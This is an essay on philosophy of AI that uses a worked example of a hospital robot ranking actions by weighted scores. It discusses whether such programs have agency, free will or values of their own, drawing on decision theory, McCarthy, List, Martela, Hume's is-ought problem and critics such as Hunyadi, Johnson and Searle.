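# Whether a Program That Ranks Actions Has Values or Agency of Its Own, and the Is-Ought Problem for Machine Decision Systems

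## How a program ranks actions, and what is asked about it

Many computer programs choose what to do next by ranking their possible actions. The program gives each action a number and carries out the one with the highest. Game designers control characters this way, and researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into automated systems, have proposed similar schemes for robots that work among people. The numbers come from a coded value system, meaning the scores, weights and rules that somebody has written into the program.

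People disagree about whether such a program has agency or values of its own. Some hold that agency, the capacity to act for goals or reasons, is nothing more than weighing options and choosing one. Some of them also claim that the machine has free will. Critics reply that everything hard to explain is already built into the design, since people picked the options, scores and weights before the machine did anything. Others think a machine could come to have its own values if it learned its scores and weights from experience or rewrote them.

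### The night-care robot

A robot might be looking after a hospital ward at night when a sleeping patient is due for a dose of medicine. The robot first lists its options, which are to wake the patient for the medicine, wait until morning, or call a nurse. Three modules then score each option from 0 to 10. One module's goal is the patient's health, another's is the patient's rest, and the third's is the staff's time. Such a program is a multi-agent decision program because each module resembles a small agent with a single goal, though nothing so far depends on whether the modules really are agents.

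A further rule combines the scores. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

total = 0.5 × health + 0.3 × rest + 0.2 × staff time

| Action | Health (0.5) | Rest (0.3) | Staff time (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the patient | 8 | 2 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Wait until morning | 2 | 9 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Call a nurse | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6.4 |

Waking the patient scores 4.0 for health, 0.6 for rest and 1.8 for staff time, a total of 6.4. Calling a nurse scores 4.0, 1.8 and 0.6, which is also 6.4. Because the two actions share the top score, the robot needs a tie-breaking rule to choose between them, such as taking whichever comes first on the list or drawing at random. Once the rule has picked an action, the procedure is complete and the robot carries out that action.

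The result depends heavily on the weights. Swapping the weights on health and rest, with the scores unchanged, gives waiting 6.9, calling 6.0 and waking 5.2, so the robot lets the patient sleep. Waking scores six points higher than calling on staff time and four points lower on rest, so the two tie only if rest weighs exactly one and a half times as much as staff time. With rest at 0.31 and staff time at 0.19, the robot calls the nurse, by 6.43 to 6.33.

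Adding the scores is a choice too. Game designers often multiply instead, partly because a sum favours actions with more considerations. If the robot raised each score to the power of its weight and multiplied the results, waking would get about 5.4, waiting 4.2 and calling 6.0. Calling would win outright, because a very low score, such as the 2 that waking gets for rest, lowers the result more under multiplication than under addition.

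### A published system

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes a system of this family whose moral content is explicit. MARS, the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System, selects the ethically preferred action from a finite list of mutually exclusive actions. The user first names the relevant values, which can be duties, consequences, intentions, virtues or states of affairs. For each action and value, the user enters an impact of +1 if the action promotes the value, −1 if it demotes it and 0 if it does neither. The user also sorts the values into ranked layers (strata), and a value in a higher layer outranks everything below it, however much of the lower values is at stake. The night-care robot has no such layers, so a large enough gain in rest can always outweigh a loss in health.

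Badea's worked example is an old case from the literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla, also diabetic, has some in her house, and Hal could take it without her knowledge. The values are Hal's life, Carla's life and property. Taking the insulin scores +1, −1 and −1 on them respectively, and leaving it scores −1, +1 and +1.

In the additive model, one of several that MARS offers, the program adds up each action's impacts within the top stratum and prefers the action with the larger sum. It goes down to the next stratum only if the sums are equal. A selfish Hal, who puts only his own life in the top stratum, takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives there. Both actions then sum to zero in that stratum, so the program compares their impacts on property, and Hal leaves the insulin. A weighted version of the model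 lets values within a stratum count unequally. If Hal's life has a weight of 1.1 and Carla's has a weight of 1, taking the insulin scores 0.1 and leaving it scores −0.1, so even this nearly egalitarian Hal takes it.

The two Hals face the same facts and the same pair of actions. They differ in the moral paradigm someone entered, which is Badea's term for the ordering of the values. The user does five of the six steps in Badea's workflow (fixing the actions, the values, the strata, the impacts and the evaluation model), and the sixth is the calculation. Badea's test of correctness is that "the system should make the decision which we want it to", and Badea offers as evidence that MARS, with a suitable choice of model, reproduces the results of earlier systems. That is a reasonable standard for a tool, but the success of MARS is not evidence for or against the idea that a machine could have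 values nobody gave it.

Suppose the designer of the night-care robot uses MARS, with health in the top stratum and rest and staff time together below it. Waiting is ruled out because it demotes health while the other actions promote it. In the lower stratum, waking the patient demotes rest but saves staff time, for a sum of 0. Calling a nurse takes staff time. If the designer counts the nurse's visit as good for rest, calling also sums to 0 and the two actions remain tied. If the designer counts the visit as neutral, calling sums to −1 and the robot wakes the patient. MARS returns a set of preferred actions, made up of every action that no other action beats. Badea notes that this set may have several members, but the paper gives no rule for choosing among them.

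*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) has the same gap, although its design is rather different and uses weights as thresholds. An agent attaches a weight to each value, and a statement about the world is acceptable to that agent only if it scores at least that weight on every value to which the agent finds it relevant. In their example, someone who puts a low weight on taste will drink a good or bad cup of coffee, but someone who puts a high weight on it will refuse the bad one. The agent then looks for actions that replace unacceptable states of affairs with acceptable ones. A ward robot of this type with a threshold of 5 for rest would rule out waking the patient, however much that would help the patient's health. Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between two equally executable actions to future work, and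 they say they do not aim to build a "moral machine" that finds the best moral position. Their framework takes an agent's values as given and defines which actions are acceptable under them.

### What the numbers stand for

A utility function is a rule that gives each action or outcome a number, so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher number. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, starts with the agent's preferences and derives the numbers from them. The numbers therefore need not measure a quantity that the agent is trying to accumulate, such as pleasure, although the word "utility" suggests one.

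The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out how. Suppose an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete, so that for any two options the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Suppose they are also transitive: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. (An agent whose preferences ran in a circle could end up paying to trade its way back to where it started.) Then, and only then, somebody can assign numbers to the options such that

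u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the agent finds B at least as good as A.

These numbers represent only the order of the actions. The robot ranks waiting below waking and calling, which are tied, so 1, 2 and 2 would represent its ranking just as well as 5.5, 6.4 and 6.4.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is offered either Bangkok for certain or a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if the scale runs from 0 to 1, or 4 if it runs from 1 to 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works in general for preferences that meet two further conditions. Continuity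 requires that when one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing the same extra prize into two gambles, at the same odds, does not reverse their order. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

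The robot needs numbers of this richer kind because it adds scores together. If the rest module's score for calling a nurse changes from 6 to 5, the order inside that module stays the same, with waking worst and waiting best, but calling now totals 6.1 and the tie is broken. Comparing scores across modules is a harder problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that even lottery-based utilities do not allow comparisons between two people without further assumptions, since Cardiff may be a wonderful option for one and only the least bad option for the other. The same is true of modules with separate goals. The health and rest scores don't determine how many points of rest are worth a point of health, so that depends on the weights, which a person chose.

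A utility function also doesn't record where the preferences came from or whether they are good. Decision theory of this sort requires only that preferences be consistent. It doesn't address which desires are appropriate, and according to the encyclopedia entry, it lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons for preferring one thing to another. A robot that consistently ranked the most painful option highest would have a utility function as valid as the night-care robot's.

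Does having such a function at least show that the robot has preferences? People and programs relate to their numbers differently. According to the *Decision Theory* entry at Encyclopedia.com, rational people act as if they maximise expected utility, but they need not calculate it or even have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the utilities derived from someone's choices need not match that person's actual desires, although the best explanation of the choices may well be that they do. The robot's number need not be inferred from its choices, because the 6.4 is stored in memory and causes the movement that follows.

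That counts in the robot's favour on one reading of "preference". Some economists take preferences to be nothing more than patterns of choice, and a machine that always chooses has those. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that one thing is more desirable than another, a judgment which explains the choice, and the critics doubt that the stored number is a judgment of that kind. Decision theory cannot settle the dispute, because its practitioners use "agent" to mean something already capable of deliberation and action. Anyone who uses the theory to prove that the robot is an agent has therefore assumed the conclusion.

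### Four questions

Someone who asks whether the robot "really decides" may be asking any of four questions: whether the program acts, whether it acts freely, whether its values are its own, and whether anything in it can settle what ought to be done. For human beings, the answers to these questions can easily differ. A clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint acts, but hardly freely. A man brought up in a sect may do just as he likes, but on values that other people instilled in him. And plenty of people act freely on their own values and do what they ought not to.

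Writers on machines often move quickly from one of these questions to another. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes from intentionality to free will to moral agency in little more than a sentence. The legal scholar Laukyte defines an agent as any entity that is rational and interactive, then derives responsibility and personhood from that definition. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* is more careful. It reports the general view that a moral agent, meaning one bound by moral standards, must be able to choose its acts freely. On that view, an entity that can act may still lack the freedom that moral agency requires.

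Whether the program acts depends on how much the definition of action requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act. The standard conception explains action in terms of intention, and the standard theory holds that the agent's mental states cause it, so the robot would need something that counts as a mental state. The same entry allows that beings incapable of intentional action may still show genuine agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) uses "some degree of agency" to mean a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. A robot that fetches a nurse would seem to have that capacity. There is no agreed minimum for agency. The first session of a May 2026 symposium on philosophy and AI took up the minimal conditions for speaking of it (IVADO, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, 2026).

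Another question concerns free will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) treats as a significant kind of control over one's actions. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone could have it if determinism were true, that is, if the distant past and the laws of nature made everything that happens inevitable. Compatibilists hold that people could. Thomas Hobbes, an early compatibilist, held that a person is free if nothing stops him from doing what he has the will to do, even though earlier causes gave him that will.

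The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the main arguments on the other side. If only one future is possible, nobody can do otherwise than they do. And if conditions that held before a person's birth were sufficient for the action, that person is not its ultimate source. Libertarians about free will accept this kind of reasoning but hold that people are free, so they need choices that earlier causes do not fix and that the agent still controls. The control is the harder part to explain. The Encyclopedia's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes the worry that if two worlds match in every detail up to the moment of choice, and the agent steals in one but not in the other, the difference looks like luck. As long as its tie-breaking rule is fixed, the night-care robot always gives the same output for the same input, so if it is free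 at all, it is free in the compatibilist's sense.

For the robot to have values of its own, they must belong to it and not only to the people who built or use it. Its program contains a number for health, but a printed price list also contains valuations, and nobody supposes that the paper values anything. Unlike the numbers on a price list, the robot's numbers drive what it does. The dispute is over whether this difference is enough to give the robot values of its own, or whether it would also need something else, such as a role in setting those numbers.

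The is-ought problem goes back to David Hume. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason can discover only truth and falsehood, not right and wrong. He suggests that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. You find the vice only when you look inward and notice a feeling of disapproval. In the remark that made the section famous, Hume observes that the moralists he has read begin with statements about what is and is not, then suddenly put an "ought" in every sentence. He wants the change explained, because he cannot see "how this new relation can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different".

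The is-ought gap separates the two kinds of statement, and the robot's printout is on the "is" side. It is a fact that waking the patient scores 6.4 and that a designer set health at 0.5. Whatever a survey of the ward might reveal about what nurses would have done is also a fact. To get from any of these facts to the claim that the robot ought to wake the patient, somebody has to add a bridge premise, a normative statement such as "the robot ought to do what nurses prefer". Hume would ask for a reason for that premise as well.

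## The view that weighing options is enough for agency and free will

The night-care robot lists three actions, works out a total for each and carries out one with the highest. Some writers think that choosing is no more than this, for people as well as for machines, and that anything which does it has at least a little free will. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The program represents several actions that it could take.
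2. It predicts what each action would lead to.
3. It ranks the results by its values.
4. It carries out the action that comes top, and does so because that action came top.
5. Choosing consists in doing these four things.
6. Therefore the program chooses.

The numbered version is a reconstruction, and none of the authors below puts the case in quite these words. The first four premises describe how a program works, so an engineer could mostly check them. The exception is the word "its" in the third, which critics say assumes that the values belong to the program. The fifth premise is a philosophical claim, supported by the difficulty of naming anything else that people do when they make up their minds. Someone with two job offers imagines taking each, compares the results and accepts the one they prefer. If it turned out that neurons did all this by fixed rules, it would be odd to conclude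 that the person never decided.

Whether the robot satisfies the second premise depends on where its scores come from. The robot predicts if its health module works out that a woken patient will take the medicine and that the drug will then stay at a safe level in the blood, and gives waking the patient an 8 for that reason. But if a pharmacist typed the 8 into a table beside "wake the patient", only the pharmacist predicted anything. Badea's MARS is like the second case, because the user enters every impact by hand.

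### What a deterministic machine can do

The first premise refers to actions that the program *could* take. But given its scores and a fixed tie-breaking rule, the robot was always going to do what it did. *Free Will, Even for Robots* (McCarthy, 2000) proposes a meaning of "could" for such a machine. It treats the world as a system of connected parts that send each other signals. To find out what one part can do, you imagine cutting its outgoing wires and feeding signals into them from outside. The part can bring about a result if some sequence of signals along those wires would bring it about, even if the part will never send that sequence.

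McCarthy's example has three simple machines, each of which holds a number that starts at 0. The second machine's number grows by whatever signals it receives from the other two, and it never falls. The first machine begins by sending a 2, so the second jumps from 0 to 2 and is never at 1. If the first had sent a 1 instead, the second would have moved to 1, so the first machine can put the second at 1, but won't. The third machine can't, because the first sends its 2 whatever the third sends. McCarthy took his motto, "I can, but I won't", from Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

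The same test works on the parts of the night-care robot. If the staff-time module gave 10 to calling a nurse and 0 to everything else, calling would win with 7.8, so the module can get the nurse called, although its actual scores don't. It can't make the robot wait, because even if it gave 10 to waiting and 0 to the other two actions, waiting would total only 5.7, while calling would have 5.8 from health and rest. Testing the robot as a whole means cutting the connection between the program and the motors. The robot can wait, because some signals to the motors would leave the patient asleep until morning, but it can't cure the patient, because no signal would do that.

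On this definition, what an agent can do depends on its place in the world and hardly at all on what is inside it. This gives strange results for people. If the boundary between the agent and the world is drawn at the joints, a man can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. Moving the boundary inwards, to the nerves that drive the muscles, rules out the jump but still allows him to ride a unicycle. McCarthy also imagines a boundary at an "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain. The man then cannot dial the president's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. If the boundary is moved all the way in, he can do only what he actually does. McCarthy thinks that no single place is correct and that people use several of these notions, sometimes in one sentence.

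An incompatibilist will reply that McCarthy's test shows only what would happen if the robot's output were different, while the worry about determinism is that the output could not have been different, given the past and the laws of nature. McCarthy doesn't try to answer this objection. He says that he will not console people who find determinism distressing, and he suggests that his sense of "can" is the one that matters in practice. His example is East Germany, which took away its citizens' choices without removing the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

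That is a fair reply to someone who wants freedom from physics, but it helps less with compulsions. If the cut is made outside the compulsion, a man who is terrified of lifts counts as able to step into one, because his legs would carry him in if they received the signal. To say that his fear takes away his freedom, you have to make the cut further in, and McCarthy gives no rule for where to make it.

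### Choosing in two stages

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, turns from what a machine can do to how it decides. The process has two stages. In the first, the machine works out which actions are available and what would follow from each. In the second, it picks the action whose consequences it prefers. He writes Result(a, s) for the situation that follows if the agent does action a in situation s. For two actions the rule is then

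Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂.

McCarthy's "greedy John" has two actions available. The first would leave him with $2 million and the second with $1 million, and John prefers any situation in which he is richer. These facts and the rule logically imply that John takes the first action.

The function Result gives the consequences of both actions without specifying which one John will take. McCarthy calls this part of the theory nondeterministic because it has a branch for each action. The rule for choosing then removes all the branches but one. The machine needs the branching part even if it is fully deterministic, because it can compare two actions only after working out what each would lead to, including the one it will never perform. It also cannot start from a forecast of its own decision, because nothing in the machine contains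 the answer until the computation ends.

McCarthy uses this to explain why people feel free. He suggests the feeling arises at the end of the first stage, when a person can see the options but has not yet decided. In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) goes further, claiming that a robot that reasons about its choices must regard itself as having a kind of free will, "and indeed has" it. But that the robot must regard itself this way does not imply that it has free will. A machine might have to treat three actions as open in order to compare them, even if only one was ever going to happen.

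Blum and Blum (2022) accept only the first half of McCarthy's argument. They imagine a robot in a deterministic world such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and they base their account on the fact that computation takes time. In their view, the robot cannot have free will as people usually understand it, but it can firmly and rightly believe that it does. Whether McCarthy's conclusion follows depends on what "free will" means. If it means the ability to compare options and act on the comparison, the robot already has free will and its belief is true.

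### Chess programs, lookup tables and apes

McCarthy's standard example is a chess program that lists the legal moves, tries each one to get a score, and plays the highest-scoring move. He ascribes "a little free will" to the program because it considers alternatives, but none to a car.

McCarthy's criterion for free will concerns how a program chooses its moves, not how well it plays. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for every one. A program that looked up its moves in a table of these would play exactly like one that compared them, but on McCarthy's account only the second would have free will. For the same reason, it matters whether the robot worked out its 8 or read it off a list. Ken Thompson had built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces.

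The same criterion excludes almost all animals. McCarthy thinks that a frog flicking its tongue at a fly reacts directly to what it sees, without comparing the outcomes of eating the fly and missing it. He is less sure about apes and proposes an experiment. An ape moves a lever that knocks a treat off a shelf to the left or the right. The treat bounces off six baffles and ends up with either that ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, which gives 64 arrangements, so an ape could in principle learn them one by one. But if it practised on 32 arrangements and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape was following the bounces in its head.

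McCarthy deserves credit for a theory that can be tested this way, but its results are peculiar. It implies that Greedy John, who consists of a handful of formulas, has free will and that a dog probably doesn't. McCarthy also notes that practice often replaces comparison with an automatic response, so on his theory an experienced nurse who sees at once what to do exercises less free will in that moment than a student who has to think it through. He accepts such results because he is isolating one ability, and he leaves praise and blame out of the theory. Someone who thinks free will is whatever makes the nurse answerable for what she does will take these results as evidence that he has isolated the wrong ability.

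### How a machine could have more free will

McCarthy treats free will as a matter of degree, and in his first paper he briefly considers what a chess program lacks. The program reduces each move to a number and compares only the numbers. A human player also compares the consequences in detail, and may prefer one position because it has an open file for a rook, without giving either position a number. Human players also think about the whole set of available moves. They call a position cramped when it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents.

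People also act in order to have more choices later. In one of McCarthy's examples, someone takes the car to work instead of the bicycle so that they can shop on the way home. McCarthy defines one situation as at least as free as another if everything a single action could achieve from the second is also achievable from the first. More freedom in this sense is usually better, but people sometimes want less of it, as when they burn their bridges or promise to love until death. McCarthy says he cannot yet formalise when.

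A machine may also know that it has choices. Such a machine could represent the fact that it could have bought a cheap ticket yesterday, and learn from the mistake. McCarthy thinks useful robots will need this ability.

The night-care robot has very few of the abilities McCarthy describes. It compares totals and looks one step ahead, but never evaluates its options as a set. A robot with more of these abilities might take into account that calling a nurse leaves open whether to wake the patient, while waking the patient can't be undone. None of the night-care robot's three modules scores that difference.

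### List's conditions and the intentional stance

Starting from how people explain behaviour, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

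The robot seems to do well by these criteria. List counts an assignment of utilities as a desire, and the robot's totals are roughly that. He uses two tests for causal control, with the example of raising an arm to vote yes. The arm would have stayed down without the intention to vote yes, and it would still have gone up with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The robot's weights affect its actions in a similar way. If the weights on health and rest had been swapped, it would have let the patient sleep.

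To decide whether a system really has beliefs and desires, List draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, a way of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it wants and believes, then expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. People predict chess opponents this way without knowing anything about their brains. For Dennett, whatever is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He instead treats success in explaining a system this way as evidence that it is an agent, just as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence for gravity.

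Alternative possibilities are harder to reconcile with a deterministic program. In some of his work, Dennett argues that free will does not require them. His example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" when told to renounce his criticism of the Church, yet still seems to have acted freely. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

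List's general answer relies on levels of description. A computer's exact state, down to every logic gate, may allow only one next step. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is coarser, and many exact states fit it. List argues that several actions can therefore be possible under the coarser description even when the exact state allows only one. He also argues that the possibilities at this coarser level are the ones that matter for free will.

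Suppose we describe the robot only as believing that a dose is due and wanting to protect health, rest and staff time. Some machines that fit this description have a weight on rest slightly above 0.3 and call the nurse, while others have a slightly lower weight and wake the patient, so both actions are possible under this description. But the weights look like part of the robot's goals, so a full description at the level of agency would surely include them. Only one action would then be possible, with the tie-breaking rule settling any tie. Human beings have no such numbers written down, so a coarse description may be the best there is for them. This makes List's argument stronger for people than for a program whose values we can print out.

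### Agents built on language models

List leaves open whether any existing system meets his conditions. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, says that some do. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he considers agents that combine a large language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. His two cases are Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a hypothetical assassin drone. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain the behavior of either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

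He says the agents have *functional* free will, as distinct from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. He doesn't claim that they are conscious. List agrees with the general approach but would drop the distinction because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. In List's view, free will belongs to the level of agents, and there is no physical version to compare it with.

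An invented drone gives little support to the strong claim that no other explanation is viable. Voyager is a real system that sets itself goals and changes its tactics when they fail, and anyone predicting what it will do next should consider those goals. But an engineer who wants to know why it keeps failing may learn more from the text that the model received. Whether language models have stable beliefs at all is also disputed, since their answers to the same question can change with its wording. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who consider the matter largely empirical and argue that belief-like states might help a model predict text.

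In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that AI has no moral compass unless somebody programs one in, and that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct it. So even on his view, an agent may choose freely based on values that other people gave it. List says that free will in his sense isn't enough for moral responsibility, which would also require moral agency, including a capacity to think about right and wrong.

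### What several modules add

None of these accounts requires more than one goal. Greedy John, for example, wants only money. Still, a robot whose modules favor different actions looks more like a person torn between duties, and a defender might hope that this conflict makes the robot's choice more its own.

Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist, devised a method for such conflicts in the 1990s and called it W-learning. Each module learns from rewards how good every action is for its own goal. It also learns a number, W, which estimates how much it will lose if another module gets its way. The module with the largest W then controls the robot. In the simplest form, the loss is

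W = (value to this module of its own favourite action) − (value to this module of the action that would otherwise win).

The weighted scores from the ward can stand in for the learned values. If the rest module gets its way and the robot waits, health falls from 4.0 to 1.0, a loss of 3.0. If health gets its way and the robot wakes the patient, rest falls from 2.7 to 0.6, a loss of only 2.1. Health has the most to lose, so it wins. (It values waking and calling equally, so the robot still has a tie to break.)

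W-learning can give a different result from adding the modules' scores. Suppose the hospital installs a fourth module, for the other patients' sleep, which contributes 2.0 points to waiting and nothing to the other actions. If the scores are added, waiting now wins by 7.5 to 6.4. Under W-learning, the robot does not wait, because the health module still stands to lose 3.0 points, more than any other single module, and the smaller losses are not added together.

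With W-learning, no central formula dictates the compromise. That may be what people have in mind when they say that the robot itself resolves the conflict. But the losses are comparable only because the modules' values share a scale, which depends on how large a reward each module receives for reaching its goal. And competition can leave the robot without any consistent ranking of its own. Imagine three modules that score actions A, B and C as follows:

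| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First module | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Second module | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Third module | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If only A and B are available, the first module stands to lose 4 and the others 2 each, so the robot does A. Between B and C, the second module has the most at stake, so the robot does B. Between C and A, it does C. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, even though each module has its own utility function.

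The robot's circular preferences make the third premise harder to satisfy, because there may be no single ranking for it to act on. They don't show that it isn't an agent, since people have circular preferences too. List compares AI systems with corporations, which he thinks can be agents over and above their members, and economists often explain a firm's conduct by supposing that the firm as a whole maximises profit. A robot with circular preferences would be harder to explain in that way, and an observer might do better to treat it as three agents in one body.

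### Thermostats

A common objection to views of this kind is that they count too many things as agents with free will. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than its setting. You could loosely say that it believes the room is cold, wants it warmer and chooses to turn on the heating. If that is enough to make it an agent with free will, the terms "agent" and "free will" lose most of their meaning.

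McCarthy ascribes beliefs to a thermostat, such as that the room is too hot or too cold. He compares including such minimal cases to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. He need not also ascribe free will to the thermostat, because an ordinary one reacts to the temperature without working out what would happen if it did something else. The thermostat is therefore not a counterexample to his account. Greedy John is a better one, but McCarthy accepts that John has free will of the simplest kind, just as a chess program has a little and a person has a lot.

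That reply is consistent, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting. Saying that the night-care robot has free will then means only that it compares a few outcomes before it moves, which its designer already knew. The conclusion gives no reason to think that the robot has the further abilities people care about when they ask whether somebody acted freely.

List argues instead that we should ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test because we can explain it more simply as a mechanical device. List says the same of a chess computer, since a fixed rule takes each position on the board to the next, and mentioning choice adds nothing. He admits in a note that it may be impossible to state the rule without the program's scoring function, in which case the explanation still refers to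 goals. If his verdict stands, he and McCarthy disagree about McCarthy's favourite example. The night-care robot would fail List's test for the same reason, because one line of arithmetic describes its whole decision. A language-model agent has a better chance of passing, since nobody can explain much of what it does by tracing billions of numerical operations.

This reply creates a new problem, because List says that an AI system might qualify if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible, and what is feasible depends on who is explaining. McCarthy imagines Martians who can predict a chess program by following its electronics, while a human player can only rule out the obviously bad moves. If researchers came to understand language models as well as the Martians understand the chess program, List's test would no longer support ascribing free will to the models, though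 the models themselves had not changed. List can answer that explanatory need is only evidence of free will, and that the models' capacities are the same. But then the fact that a chess computer fails the test doesn't show that it lacks free will, and the thermostat objection needs another answer.

Others want a stricter definition. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, wants AI researchers to reserve "agent" for things that can act autonomously and have something be "up to" them, which is closer to how philosophers use the word. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, objects that he conflates free will with functional autonomy, the ability to operate without step-by-step direction. It warns that developers could use this broader sense of the term to shift blame onto their systems.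 List separates free will from moral responsibility, so in theory a system's free will would not excuse its developers. But that distinction may be lost in a courtroom or a press release, where "the robot chose freely" will sound like an excuse for whoever set the weights.

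## The view that the machine has no values of its own

If the night-care robot wakes a patient who needed the sleep, the family will complain to the hospital that bought the robot or to the engineers who set its weights. Critics of the idea that weighing options is enough for a machine to have values of its own think the robot's values belong to those people too. One argument is that the designers chose the values and the program only carries them out. The other is that nothing matters to the robot, wherever its weights came from. Either argument could hold without the other. A machine that arrived at its own weights might still care about nothing, and a conscript who carries out other people's plans still cares whether he gets shot.

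### Carrying out somebody else's values

The philosopher Mark Hunyadi objects to the phrase "artificial moral agent". People have to decide which ethical principles to program into such a machine before it can do anything, and for Hunyadi that decision is the moral choice. The machine only carries it out, much as a solicitor executes a will whatever she thinks of the heirs. On Hunyadi's view, though, the machine differs from the solicitor because it has no opinion of its own to set aside.

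Hunyadi starts from the philosopher James Moor's classification, which runs from machines whose actions have ethical consequences up to full ethical agents. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* (2015) illustrates the lower end with knives. Any knife has ethical consequences, because people can use it for surgery or as a weapon. The blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal is one level higher, because its makers designed it to do less harm. The next level is explicit ethical agents, which can reason about ethics, and the highest is full ethical agents, which can make moral judgments and justify them.

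In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor hopes that robots will someday act *from* ethical principles and not only according to them, at least in limited situations. The distinction comes from Immanuel Kant, whose shopkeeper charges a child the fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but for another reason. Hunyadi uses the same distinction to argue that the machine has no values of its own. The night-care robot gives the patient's health half of the total weight, as a good nurse might, but it does so because a file contains the number 0.5.

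Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), also denies that computers are moral agents, but she gives them a larger role in what happens. She finds that they meet four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency. The robot moves, for instance, and its movement does a patient good or harm. But it lacks the right kind of mental state. Even if somebody interpreted its stored totals as mental states, Johnson would say that the robot has no "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

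Yet Johnson distinguishes computers from rocks and rivers because computers have intentionality, the philosophers' term for being about something or directed at it. Somebody who wanted patients to get their medicine built the robot to respond when a dose is due, and the robot stays directed at that end when its designer is absent. For Johnson, this directedness comes from the designer, and the robot is a component in what people do with it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a similar view of current systems. It defines artificial agency as behaviour that appears goal-directed but derives from "programmed or trained objectives", and it places responsibility on those who design and delegate.

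John Searle's distinction between original and derived meaning gives a reason to deny that the robot's numbers are values, even though they determine what it does. A person's thirst is about water whether or not anyone interprets it, but the French sentence "j'ai soif" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. Searle thought the symbols in a computer were like the sentence, in that they mean something only to the people who write and read them.

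The robot's table seems to support his view. If someone renamed the three actions "send by air", "hold" and "send by road", and the three columns "speed", "care" and "cost", the same program could dispatch parcels. The totals would not change, so nothing in the arithmetic is about patients.

But if the health module reads a sensor, its score rises and falls with the state of a particular patient's blood, whatever label the column has. Some philosophers think that any state, in a brain or anywhere else, comes to be about something through reliable connections of this kind. They could accept that a robot with sensors has a little meaning of its own while denying this of a robot that reads a table typed by a pharmacist. Searle considered computers with cameras and motors and denied that these additions gave them meaning of their own. His distinction therefore counts against the robot having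 its own values only if he is right about where original meaning comes from, which is as hard a question as the one about values.

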